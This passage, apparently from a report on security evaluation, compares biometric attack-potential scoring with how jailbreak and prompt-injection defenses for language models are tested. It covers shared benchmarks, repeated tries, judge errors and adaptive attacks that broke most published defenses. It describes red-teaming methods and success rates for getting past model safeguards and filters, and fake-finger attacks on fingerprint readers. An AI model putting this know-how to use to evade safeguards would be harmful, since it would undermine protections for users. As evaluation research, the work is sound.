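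BEAT added a sixth factor, the difficulty of getting the victim's biometric characteristic. An attacker can often copy a face from social media, but may need the victim's cooperation, or a lot of luck, to get a detailed 3D model of a finger. BEAT rates this difficulty as immediate, easy, moderate or difficult.

The FIDO Alliance used BEAT's factors to create the three levels for its spoofing tests. It dropped knowledge of the product and the window of opportunity, because anyone can buy a phone and study it at home. It also ignores the difference between identification and exploitation. That leaves four factors:

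| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Getting the characteristic | Fingerprint example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Immediate or easy | A lifted print, printed on paper |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialized | Moderate | A gelatin cast from a mold |
| C | Over a week | One or more experts | Specialized or bespoke | Difficult | A model that imitates sweat or veins |

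In FIDO's scheme, a single factor can move an attack up to Level B or C even if the others are all low, because FIDO doesn't add points. An attack that takes an expert one afternoon with standard equipment is therefore Level C. The same attack would score 6 points in the CEM, well within Basic, if it needed only public information and access were unlimited. FIDO's method is simpler to apply, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that is difficult in one respect from one that is difficult in every respect.

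FIDO expects an attack's level to change as information about it spreads. The level also depends on the available tools, as with the deepfake videos FIDO added to Levels A and B in August 2023. A video made from one photo with a cheap, readily available tool is now Level A, and one made from several photos or video frames with such a tool is Level B. Today's Level C videos still take more sophisticated tools, but attackers will be able to make them with Level A effort as the cheap tools improve.

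### Scoring a fake fingerprint

*On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a presentation on the website of the US standards agency NIST, rates several steps in an attack on a fingerprint reader. One is making a fake finger from an image of the victim's print. Another is getting past liveness detection, which checks whether the finger is real. The points here are the CEM's points for those ratings:

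| Factor | Making the fake | Getting past liveness detection |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 22 |
| Attack potential | Basic | High |

A biometric reader without liveness detection would fail at every AVA_VAN level if this fake worked on it. With liveness detection, it could meet AVA_VAN.4, as long as nobody found an easier attack.

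The 8 points are for an attacker who already has an image of the print. In the presentation, lifting a latent print (the mark a finger leaves on a surface) is a separate step that takes a proficient person up to a day. Evaluators don't count the same expertise twice, so if the whole attack still takes no more than a week with the same equipment, only the rating for window of opportunity might change. Easy access to something the victim has touched brings the total to 9, which is still Basic. Moderate access brings it to 12 (Enhanced-Basic), and difficult access brings it to 18 (Moderate).

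The score therefore depends heavily on who the attacker is. A colleague can get the victim's fingerprint from a coffee cup, while a stranger might have to follow the victim for weeks to get one. Someone who steals the victim's phone may find a print on it. Under FIDO's rules, a cast made from a latent print is Level B in all of these cases, mainly because turning a flat image into a mold takes some skill.

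Common Criteria's guidance for fingerprint readers, *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), takes its points from the CEM but scores identification and exploitation separately and adds the two scores, as smartcard evaluators do. Its own bands run from under 20 points for Basic to over 42 for Beyond High. If repeating the fake-finger attack took as much work as developing it, the total would be 8 + 8 = 16, which is still Basic.

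Readers need to know which method produced a total to interpret it. If the easiest working attack scores 20 points, the product resists attackers with Moderate potential under the CEM, but only those with Basic potential under the smartcard and fingerprint methods.

### Are the points more than expert opinion?

Experts chose the points, and Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need to change for different technologies. For example, the CEM doesn't show that a difficult window of opportunity adds as much to an attack as three months of work, although both score 10. Evaluators also need judgment to apply the points. They can choose values between two steps, and a difference of one point can move an attack into another band.

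The Biometrics iTC (2023), a technical group that writes Common Criteria requirements for biometric products, published a question about one such score. Its test instructions gave a set of curved fake fingerprints 8 points because the attacker supposedly didn't need the victim's cooperation, but the instructions for making the fakes required it. A higher score could remove these fakes from the group's required tests, which cover attacks with Basic potential.

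Several safeguards should make scores more consistent, though they don't show that the points are right. Smartcard evaluators have to justify each score in their report, developers can challenge it, and certification bodies can provide reference examples. ISO's standard on evaluating biometric recognition includes sample calculations. The best argument for the method is probably that the evaluator has to write down each factor. A reader who disagrees about the victim's cooperation can change that one factor and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with an overall verdict of "difficult".

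### What happens when attack methods become public

Attack potential can fall quickly after someone publishes a method. For example, the 22-point attack on liveness detection drops to 15 points if the detector's design leaks, because the knowledge score falls from 7 to 0. That moves the attack from High to Moderate. If someone then publishes instructions that a proficient person can follow within a week, the total falls to 9, or Basic. At that point the biometric reader no longer meets any AVA_VAN level, even though the device is unchanged.

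Common Criteria warns that its sample scores for fingerprint attacks hold only while the attacks remain unpublished. Most of the points come from identification, which an attacker can skip by following a published method.

In the conference talk *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that evaluators are also slow to catch up with public knowledge. Real attackers include experts with practically unlimited resources, while laboratories have limited budgets and varying expertise. The gap is widest for products that anyone can buy, because outsiders can study them for as long as they like. It is narrower for products in restricted environments, where attackers struggle to get access or inside information.

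Ruiz Gualda objected in particular to a rule that evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 don't need to know about attacks from specific conference papers or detailed university theses. A real attacker can read those papers whatever level the developer chose. The 2022 edition of the CEM still contains the rule.

An evaluator who overestimates the effort an attack takes, and so scores it too high, can leave customers with a weakness that is easy to exploit. Ruiz Gualda showed why with a flowchart. If the score is above the level that the developer is aiming for, the product passes and the developer doesn't have to fix the weakness. If the score is within that level, the developer has to change the product or restrict how people can use it.

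Ruiz Gualda wanted evaluators to keep up with public research and match their scores to attacks "in the street"; he didn't propose abandoning attack potential. Some later measures do part of this, such as the smartcard rule that stops counting development work after a certain date, and FIDO's plan to revise its levels. But both apply only to future evaluations, so a buyer with an old certificate still has to find out whether anyone has published an easier attack since it was issued.

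### Why the smartcard method fits software poorly

GlobalPlatform, an industry association that develops standards for secure chips and devices, has found that the smartcard method doesn't work well for software. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) explains that people use the method for purposes it was never meant for because there are few established alternatives.

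Smartcard evaluators concentrate on physical attacks, which may destroy some cards, so they count how many samples an attacker needs. That count is of little use for rating an attack over the internet. Smartcards also often share secret keys, so an attacker who extracts one key may be able to attack a whole class of cards. Many phones and other connected devices have unique keys, and breaking one device doesn't compromise the rest unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack. Developers also patch connected devices regularly, which they often can't do with smartcards.

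Another problem is that software attacks often combine several weaknesses. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that needed four, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. But smartcard evaluators score the whole attack once, using the highest level of expertise and equipment. If each weakness takes an expert just under a month to find, the time score is 3 points for one weakness and 5 for all four. The scores for expertise and equipment don't change, so an attack that requires four separate discoveries scores only two points more than an attack that requires one.

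O'Donoghue proposes factors that fit software better. Evaluators would rate general skill in software analysis separately from experience with the type of product, and would consider the attacker's software tools instead of laboratory equipment. He lists AI agents as a new topic under the time factor. He also questions whether the score should include conditions such as the victim having to open a file, since these may affect an attack's chance of success more than the difficulty of developing it.

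His draft has three levels. A product with low resistance withstands attackers who have little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools. Medium resistance means withstanding attackers with significant expertise and tools they have built or adapted themselves, but still limited time. Advanced resistance means withstanding attackers with high expertise and enough time to analyze the product in depth. GlobalPlatform would still grade attacks by the effort they take, but without the smartcard points.

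## The case for a success rate on a shared set of attacks

ENISA expects testing one new chip to take about three person-months. Running a fixed set of jailbreaks on a new chatbot takes much less work, because the attacks already exist and a program can judge the responses, so it is practical to test many models in the same way. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its chemical weapons test, and Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026 with results for 56.

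A fixed test is also good for checking whether a new version of a product is worse than the old one. Suppose the company with the 20 templates retrains its chatbot to be more helpful, runs the same test and gets a success rate of 9% instead of 5%. The goals, templates, attempt budget and judge are the same, so the retraining is the most likely cause. If the company had instead hired a red team, and the team had broken the old version in six hours and the new one in four, the company would be less sure that the retraining was the cause. The team might have been faster the second time because it was lucky or because it had learned something the first time.

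Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, recommend that developers use a shared test, decide in advance how much worse a model may do under attack for each type of harm, hold back any release that exceeds the limit, and test again whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears. They also argue that a company that fixes jailbreaks quickly has no good way to prove it to customers, so without independent measurement it has little financial incentive to keep improving.

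### How shared benchmarks score a model

Two early test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (both 2024), gave researchers a common list of harmful requests. In October 2025, MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for the AI industry, released a draft benchmark that also standardizes the attacks, the judge and the grades.

In the procedure Goel and colleagues describe, testers start with 1,200 plain harmful requests that cover 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. They send each request to the model unchanged, and a language model serving as judge marks each response as violating or non-violating. Then an attack generator rewrites every request with every jailbreak tactic in the benchmark, so no model can score well just because the hardest tactics were paired with the easiest requests. The testers send the rewritten requests to the model, and the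 same judge marks the responses.

The main result is the difference between the two rounds:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across 39 open-weight models, the share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%.

Each model also gets two grades, one for plain requests and one for requests under attack. The grades depend on how often the model gives a violating response compared with a reference model. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the boundaries as percentages, which imply that the reference model's rate is about 15.4%:

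| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | Share of responses that violate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times as many | 46.3% or more |

No model was graded above "Good" under attack, and 35 of the 39 got a lower grade than they did for plain requests. "Good" is a generous label, since a model can earn it while giving violating responses to more than a fifth of the attack prompts. A buyer can use the grade to compare a model with its competitors, but not to judge whether it is safe enough for a particular use.

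Goel and colleagues write that the benchmark doesn't assess risk, because an attacker only needs to succeed once. They found that two tactics had a large effect while the weakest had almost none. The score counts every tactic equally, so weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones, just as crude fakes would improve a pooled spoofing rate.

MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. Newer benchmarks have dealt with some of the problems of a fixed test. Artificial Analysis pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type to catch models that refuse everything. Its combined score gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones. It tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. Gray Swan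 keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Otherwise a developer could train a model to refuse the test's exact prompts without making it any harder to jailbreak.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully compare two attack success rates if both estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. They call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

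Their main case study is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks against the same version of Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Their method drew 392 responses to each harmful request, using various settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring program then chose the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge found that response harmful. The established method refined its prompt over 500 steps for each request, then drew only one response.

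So 0.89 is roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while 0.31 is the chance of success in one. The new method might still be better, but we can't tell from these numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would have been fairer to give the older method 392 tries too, using prompts from its 500 steps.

### What repeated tries do to a success rate

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds on a particular goal, which means it fails with a chance of 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times. Therefore:

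chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives:

1 − 0.99^392 = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

An attack that works one time in a hundred can have a success rate of 98% if testers count the best of 392 tries.

It is tempting to put a published success rate into this formula, but p is the chance for one goal, and a published rate is an average over many goals. The following three defenses all have a single-try rate of 1%:

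| Chance of success on each try | Goals broken after 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every goal | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% on half of the goals, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one goal in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row is the worst case for the defender and the last row is the best. When the chances are uneven across goals, the attacker wastes tries on goals that are already broken or never will be. A reader who knows just the single-try rate of 1% can conclude only that 392 repeated tries would break somewhere between 1% and 98% of the goals.

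The same problem affects Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons requests, which were 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 50 attempts per goal would break 51% of the goals on Astra and 95% on Neon. But if the breaks on Neon all came from a few weak goals, its rate after 50 attempts could be close to 5.7%, and Neon would look like the more resistant model.

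Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

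Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker succeeds without a jailbreak. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but had tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature and got a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed, and some of the requests were harmless. Even so, repeated tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of several tries also show that the attack beats repeating the unaltered request.

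Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, studied repetition directly. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating each prompt word for word until it worked or had failed ten times. Survival analysis is a method from medicine for studying how long it takes until something happens, here the first jailbreak. These are the shares of prompts that had worked by the fifth and tenth tries:

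| Model | By the 5th try | By the 10th try |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 43% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 3% | 7% |

For Phi-3 Mini, the risk per try fell as the tries went on. Topol suggests that the model has a window of vulnerability in the first six tries, when extra monitoring would help. A simpler explanation is that some prompts were more effective than others. If every prompt had the same chance of success on every try, a success rate of 52% after ten tries would imply about 31% after five, but the actual rate was 43%. The easy prompts probably worked early, leaving mostly hard ones for later tries, so the average risk fell even if the model never changed.

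Topol describes the risk for the other two models as largely constant, but only six prompts worked on Llama 3.2 and four on Qwen 3, which is too few to tell a constant risk from a falling one. Survival curves are still useful in reports because they show the result for every number of attempts up to the limit, including the single-attempt result that many testers report.

### Fixing the attempt budget

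People who favor a shared test would address the problem of unequal tries by making the attempt budget part of the test. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 published attacks. It defines the success rate at budget B (ASR@B) as the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within B calls, where a call is one response from the model under attack. It plots this rate for every budget from 1 to 100.

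He and colleagues chose calls over computing power for three reasons. Every attack that works through a chat window must call the target, but only some also use a second model to write prompts. Calls are also limited, since developers restrict how many an account can make and may ban accounts that send repeated attacks. Finally, anyone can count calls, while outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a closed model uses.

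The budget turned out to decide which attack looked best. He and colleagues compared TAP, in which a second language model searches for better prompts, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and tries again:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 (8B), 5 calls | Llama 3.1 (8B), 100 calls | GPT-4o, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 54.5% |

On Llama 3.1, TAP was the stronger attack after five calls, but Best-of-N was stronger after 100. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls. A report that gives only an average over several models at one number of calls would hide both facts.

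Some results support using fixed attacks. One set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, and only one of the eight attacks allowed up to 100 calls did better. For these models, a short list of prompts exposed most of the weaknesses that a long automated search did. That may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, whose developers have had time to train against published templates.

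Developers still have to decide which budget matters for their product. If a company closes an account after ten flagged prompts, the rate at ten calls is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker can achieve with one account, although a determined attacker will open more. Nobody can ban the user of an open-weight model, so the rates at the largest budgets are more relevant there.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also take different amounts of effort. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, about four on average, first made many calls to the attacker's own model to rewrite each prompt. He and colleagues therefore report those calls separately.

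### How judge errors distort a shared test

With equal budgets, two rates can estimate the same quantity, but the judge still has to measure it accurately. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally safe systems that score 0.60 and 0.46, attacks succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its error rates must therefore be these:

first system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

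second system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on the first system but flags 30% of the failed ones as successful. On the second system, it catches 76% and flags 16%. A developer who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt cause more made-up answers, which judges tend to count as successes. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

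False alarms also add up over repeated tries, by the same formula as real successes. If errors were independent, the 2.3% false alarm rate of Timm and colleagues' scorers would make a perfectly safe model appear broken on 21% of the goals after 10 tries and on 90% after 100. A judge probably tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so the real percentages would be lower. Still, testers who raise the number of tries need a stricter judge, or a person who checks each apparent success.

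The MLCommons draft shows how large the problem can be. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on a set of 921 labeled examples that they had rewritten with the benchmark's tactics. It missed 17.1% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. In the benchmark, the judge marked 39.9% of the responses under attack as violating. With the same error rates, the true share would be only about 19%:

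0.829 × 0.19 + 0.297 × 0.81 = 0.40

More than half of the recorded violations would then be false alarms. The judge's error rates must also have been different on plain requests, where it marked 20.1% of responses as violating. With a false alarm rate of 29.7%, it would have marked more than that even if every response had been safe. Some of the 20-point Resilience Gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but consider its signal stable enough to compare models, which is plausible only if its errors are similar across them.

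MLCommons was more cautious with the next version, 0.7. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) set out the method in February without publishing any scores. They explain that a judge's overall accuracy can hide blind spots for particular kinds of attack, and that scores would have been misleading until someone had measured the judge's reliability for each attack family.

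### Keeping the attack set comparable over time

Maple and colleagues focus on how to choose and classify the attacks. They sort attacks into four families: rewording a request, encoding it, openly telling the model to drop its rules, and arranging the parts of a prompt so that the harmful part is harder to recognize. Each family has finer categories, and every attack must fit exactly one of them. The benchmark can gain categories when new attacks appear, but old attacks must stay in their original ones.

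These rules matter because a change in the mix of attacks can look like a change in the defense. Suppose a defense blocks 95% of reworded requests and 60% of encoded ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it blocks 77.5%. If next year's test has four reworded requests for every encoded one, the same defense blocks 88%. Separate results for each family of attacks would show that the defense had not improved.

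Such strict sorting leaves out attacks that combine several techniques without a dominant one. These can be among the most effective, as the expert's combinations in Timm and colleagues' test showed.

Version 0.7 also excludes attacks that span several messages. Maple and colleagues recognize these as an important real-world threat, but such attacks are difficult to reproduce in a controlled test because the attacker reads each reply before deciding what to write next.

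## The case for testing with attackers who adapt to the defense

People who favor adaptive tests care most about the kind of attacker that MLCommons left out. They argue that a developer has to finish a defense before releasing it, and attackers can then study it and pick whatever works best against it. Attacks collected before the defense existed can't show how well it will withstand attacks designed for it.

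The company in the invented test could raise its figure to 100% just by training its filters on the 20 templates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how such figures have misled people into taking resistance to a known set of attacks for resistance to attackers.

### The precedent of adversarial images

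An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a program misclassify it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against such images, all from a leading machine learning conference. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the program more wrong. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless, sometimes by accident, so the standard attacks failed even though the program was still easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the conditions the defenses' designers had set.

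Designers responded by testing with adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020 (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 recent defenses they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, though no single strategy would have beaten all 13. Calling an attack "adaptive" in a report therefore tells readers little unless the testers also explain what they adapted.

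### Twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

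Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly for jailbreaks. The others are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The user is the victim rather than the attacker. Developers use similar filters and training against both problems, so the results are relevant to jailbreak defenses, but as weaker evidence.

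| Kind of defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that remind the model what to do or which text to trust | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 96–98% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90%, PIGuard 71% |
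| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

The designers of MetaSecAlign, for comparison, had reported a 2% success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

Most of the attacks were automated. A program proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. One version used up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because such programs sometimes find attacks that score well without achieving the attacker's goal.

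They also ran one fixed attack template on the same tasks, which allows a direct comparison. These are some of the success rates for two models:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
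| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it couldn't show whether a defense helped. The adaptive attacks could, and their results suggest that a few defenses helped somewhat. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs.

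Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defenses. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favored the participants, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

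On one task in the competition, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, and 0.4% worked when MELON protected it. A vendor could have advertised the second result as "99.6% of attacks blocked", even though participants had broken the defense.

Nasr and colleagues didn't choose the 12 defenses at random. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. The study is strong evidence that near-zero attack success rates measured with fixed attacks are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that every defense will fail.

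### Adapting or just trying again?

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, made a similar comparison for jailbreaks. They sent 300 harmful prompts to two small models, once each. Then they had another language model attack each goal up to ten times, reading the replies and revising its prompts. These are the shares of goals broken:

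| Defense | Qwen 2.5 (7B), fixed | Qwen 2.5 (7B), adaptive | Llama 3.1 (8B), fixed | Llama 3.1 (8B), adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder is a note telling the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting marks the user's message as data. The layered defense combines both and has the model check its own answer for harm. On Llama, a developer who saw only the results of the fixed attacks would have had no reason to prefer the self-reminder to spotlighting, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on almost twice as many goals against spotlighting as against the self-reminder.

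Most of the increase on Qwen came from extra tries. On a sample of 100 goals, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. Without a defense, it succeeded on 70 goals, compared with 72 when it could read the replies and 33 in the fixed test. With the layered defense, the figures were 41 with replies hidden, 48 with replies visible and 11 in the fixed test. Reading the replies may have helped a little, but the sample is too small to tell. A supporter of shared tests could fairly respond that ten varied prompts per goal, written in advance, might have exposed much of the same weakness.

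In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested AI agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds in which the attacker could adapt. Some of this increase could come from the extra attempts rather than from adaptation, since an independent 1% chance of success in each round would give a 14% chance over 15 rounds.

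Knowing how the defense works can help an attacker more than reading replies. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON on one model 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

### Defenses that held

Some designers now run adaptive tests on their own defenses. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), for example, presents a guard for AI agents and reports results by type of risk. Adaptive attacks on privacy succeeded 43.3% of the time without the guard and 8.3% with it. For the most difficult type of risk, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

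*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports much lower attack success rates for its own defense, 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models. It also reports 12.5% and 5.00% for MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The two papers used different models and attacks. With no defense, the newer paper's attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time, compared with 75% to 100% for Nasr and colleagues. Either the attacks were weaker or the small models were worse at carrying out the injected tasks. An adaptive test therefore needs the same check on an undefended model as a test with fixed attacks.

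Two defenses did better by working outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine defense setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. It cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. They caution that they tried only one adapted attack, made by hand, on a weak model.

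Both defenses probably benefit from blocking something definite. A developer can list the passwords that must not leak or the payments an agent must not make, but can't list every harmful answer about chemistry. These results therefore may not apply to jailbreaks.

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn tests

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models in two tests for the technology company Cisco. The single-turn test sent each model 2,006 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt over a conversation. The two tests ranked the models differently:

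| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok looked equally weak in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok the least. Settings also affected the results, as turning on Grok's reasoning cut its multi-turn attack success rate to 43.5%.

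Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models aren't safe on their own. The tests also left out the filters that companies often add to a model.

A bigger problem is that all three Amazon models had much lower rates in the multi-turn test. An attacker who can send several messages can start with the single-turn prompt, so extra turns shouldn't lower the attacker's success rate on the same requests. The two tests probably used different requests or tactics, which may also explain part of the increase for the other models. Cisco's results are a good reason to report both rates, but they don't measure how much adapting helps an attacker.

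### Four grades of adaptivity

People use "adaptive" for attackers with very different opportunities. A report could state which of these four grades its testers reached:

| Grade | What the attacker can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Attacks fixed before the test | The company's 20 templates |
| Adjusted to replies | The target's replies to earlier attempts | The ten-try attacker of Bayoumi and colleagues |
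| Designed with knowledge of the defense | A description of how the defense works | The 95% attack on MELON |
| With access to internals | The model's weights and activations, or a filter's scores | An attack that broke Circuit Breakers every time |

The last example comes from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which credits it to Schwinn and Geisler. They needed only three changes to an attack that the designers of Circuit Breakers had used in their own tests.

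*The Attacker Moves Second* contains results from three of these grades. Participants in the competition didn't know which defense they faced, one of the automated attackers had the methods section of each defense's paper, and another could see the filters' confidence scores. A reader who knows only that the attacks were "adaptive" can't tell whether an outsider could repeat them.

The grade of attacker knowledge that matters depends on the product. Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, while most attackers of a closed model see only its replies, though they may learn how the defense works from a paper or a former employee. The report should separately state how many attempts the attacker gets, since Bayoumi and colleagues found that extra attempts can matter more than what the attacker sees.

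The grades also help check the test itself. More access should never make an attacker weaker, so Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when attacks that use a model's internals do worse than attacks that don't. The attacks that use the internals are then probably faulty, and the defense may be weaker than it looks.

### Objections to adaptive tests

Adaptive tests are hard to repeat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that developers often update closed models without announcing it, and that the best attacks tend to come from human experts, whose work can't be rerun like a program. Automated attackers are more consistent. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 goals, they got the same totals, although the outcome changed for about a quarter of the goals.

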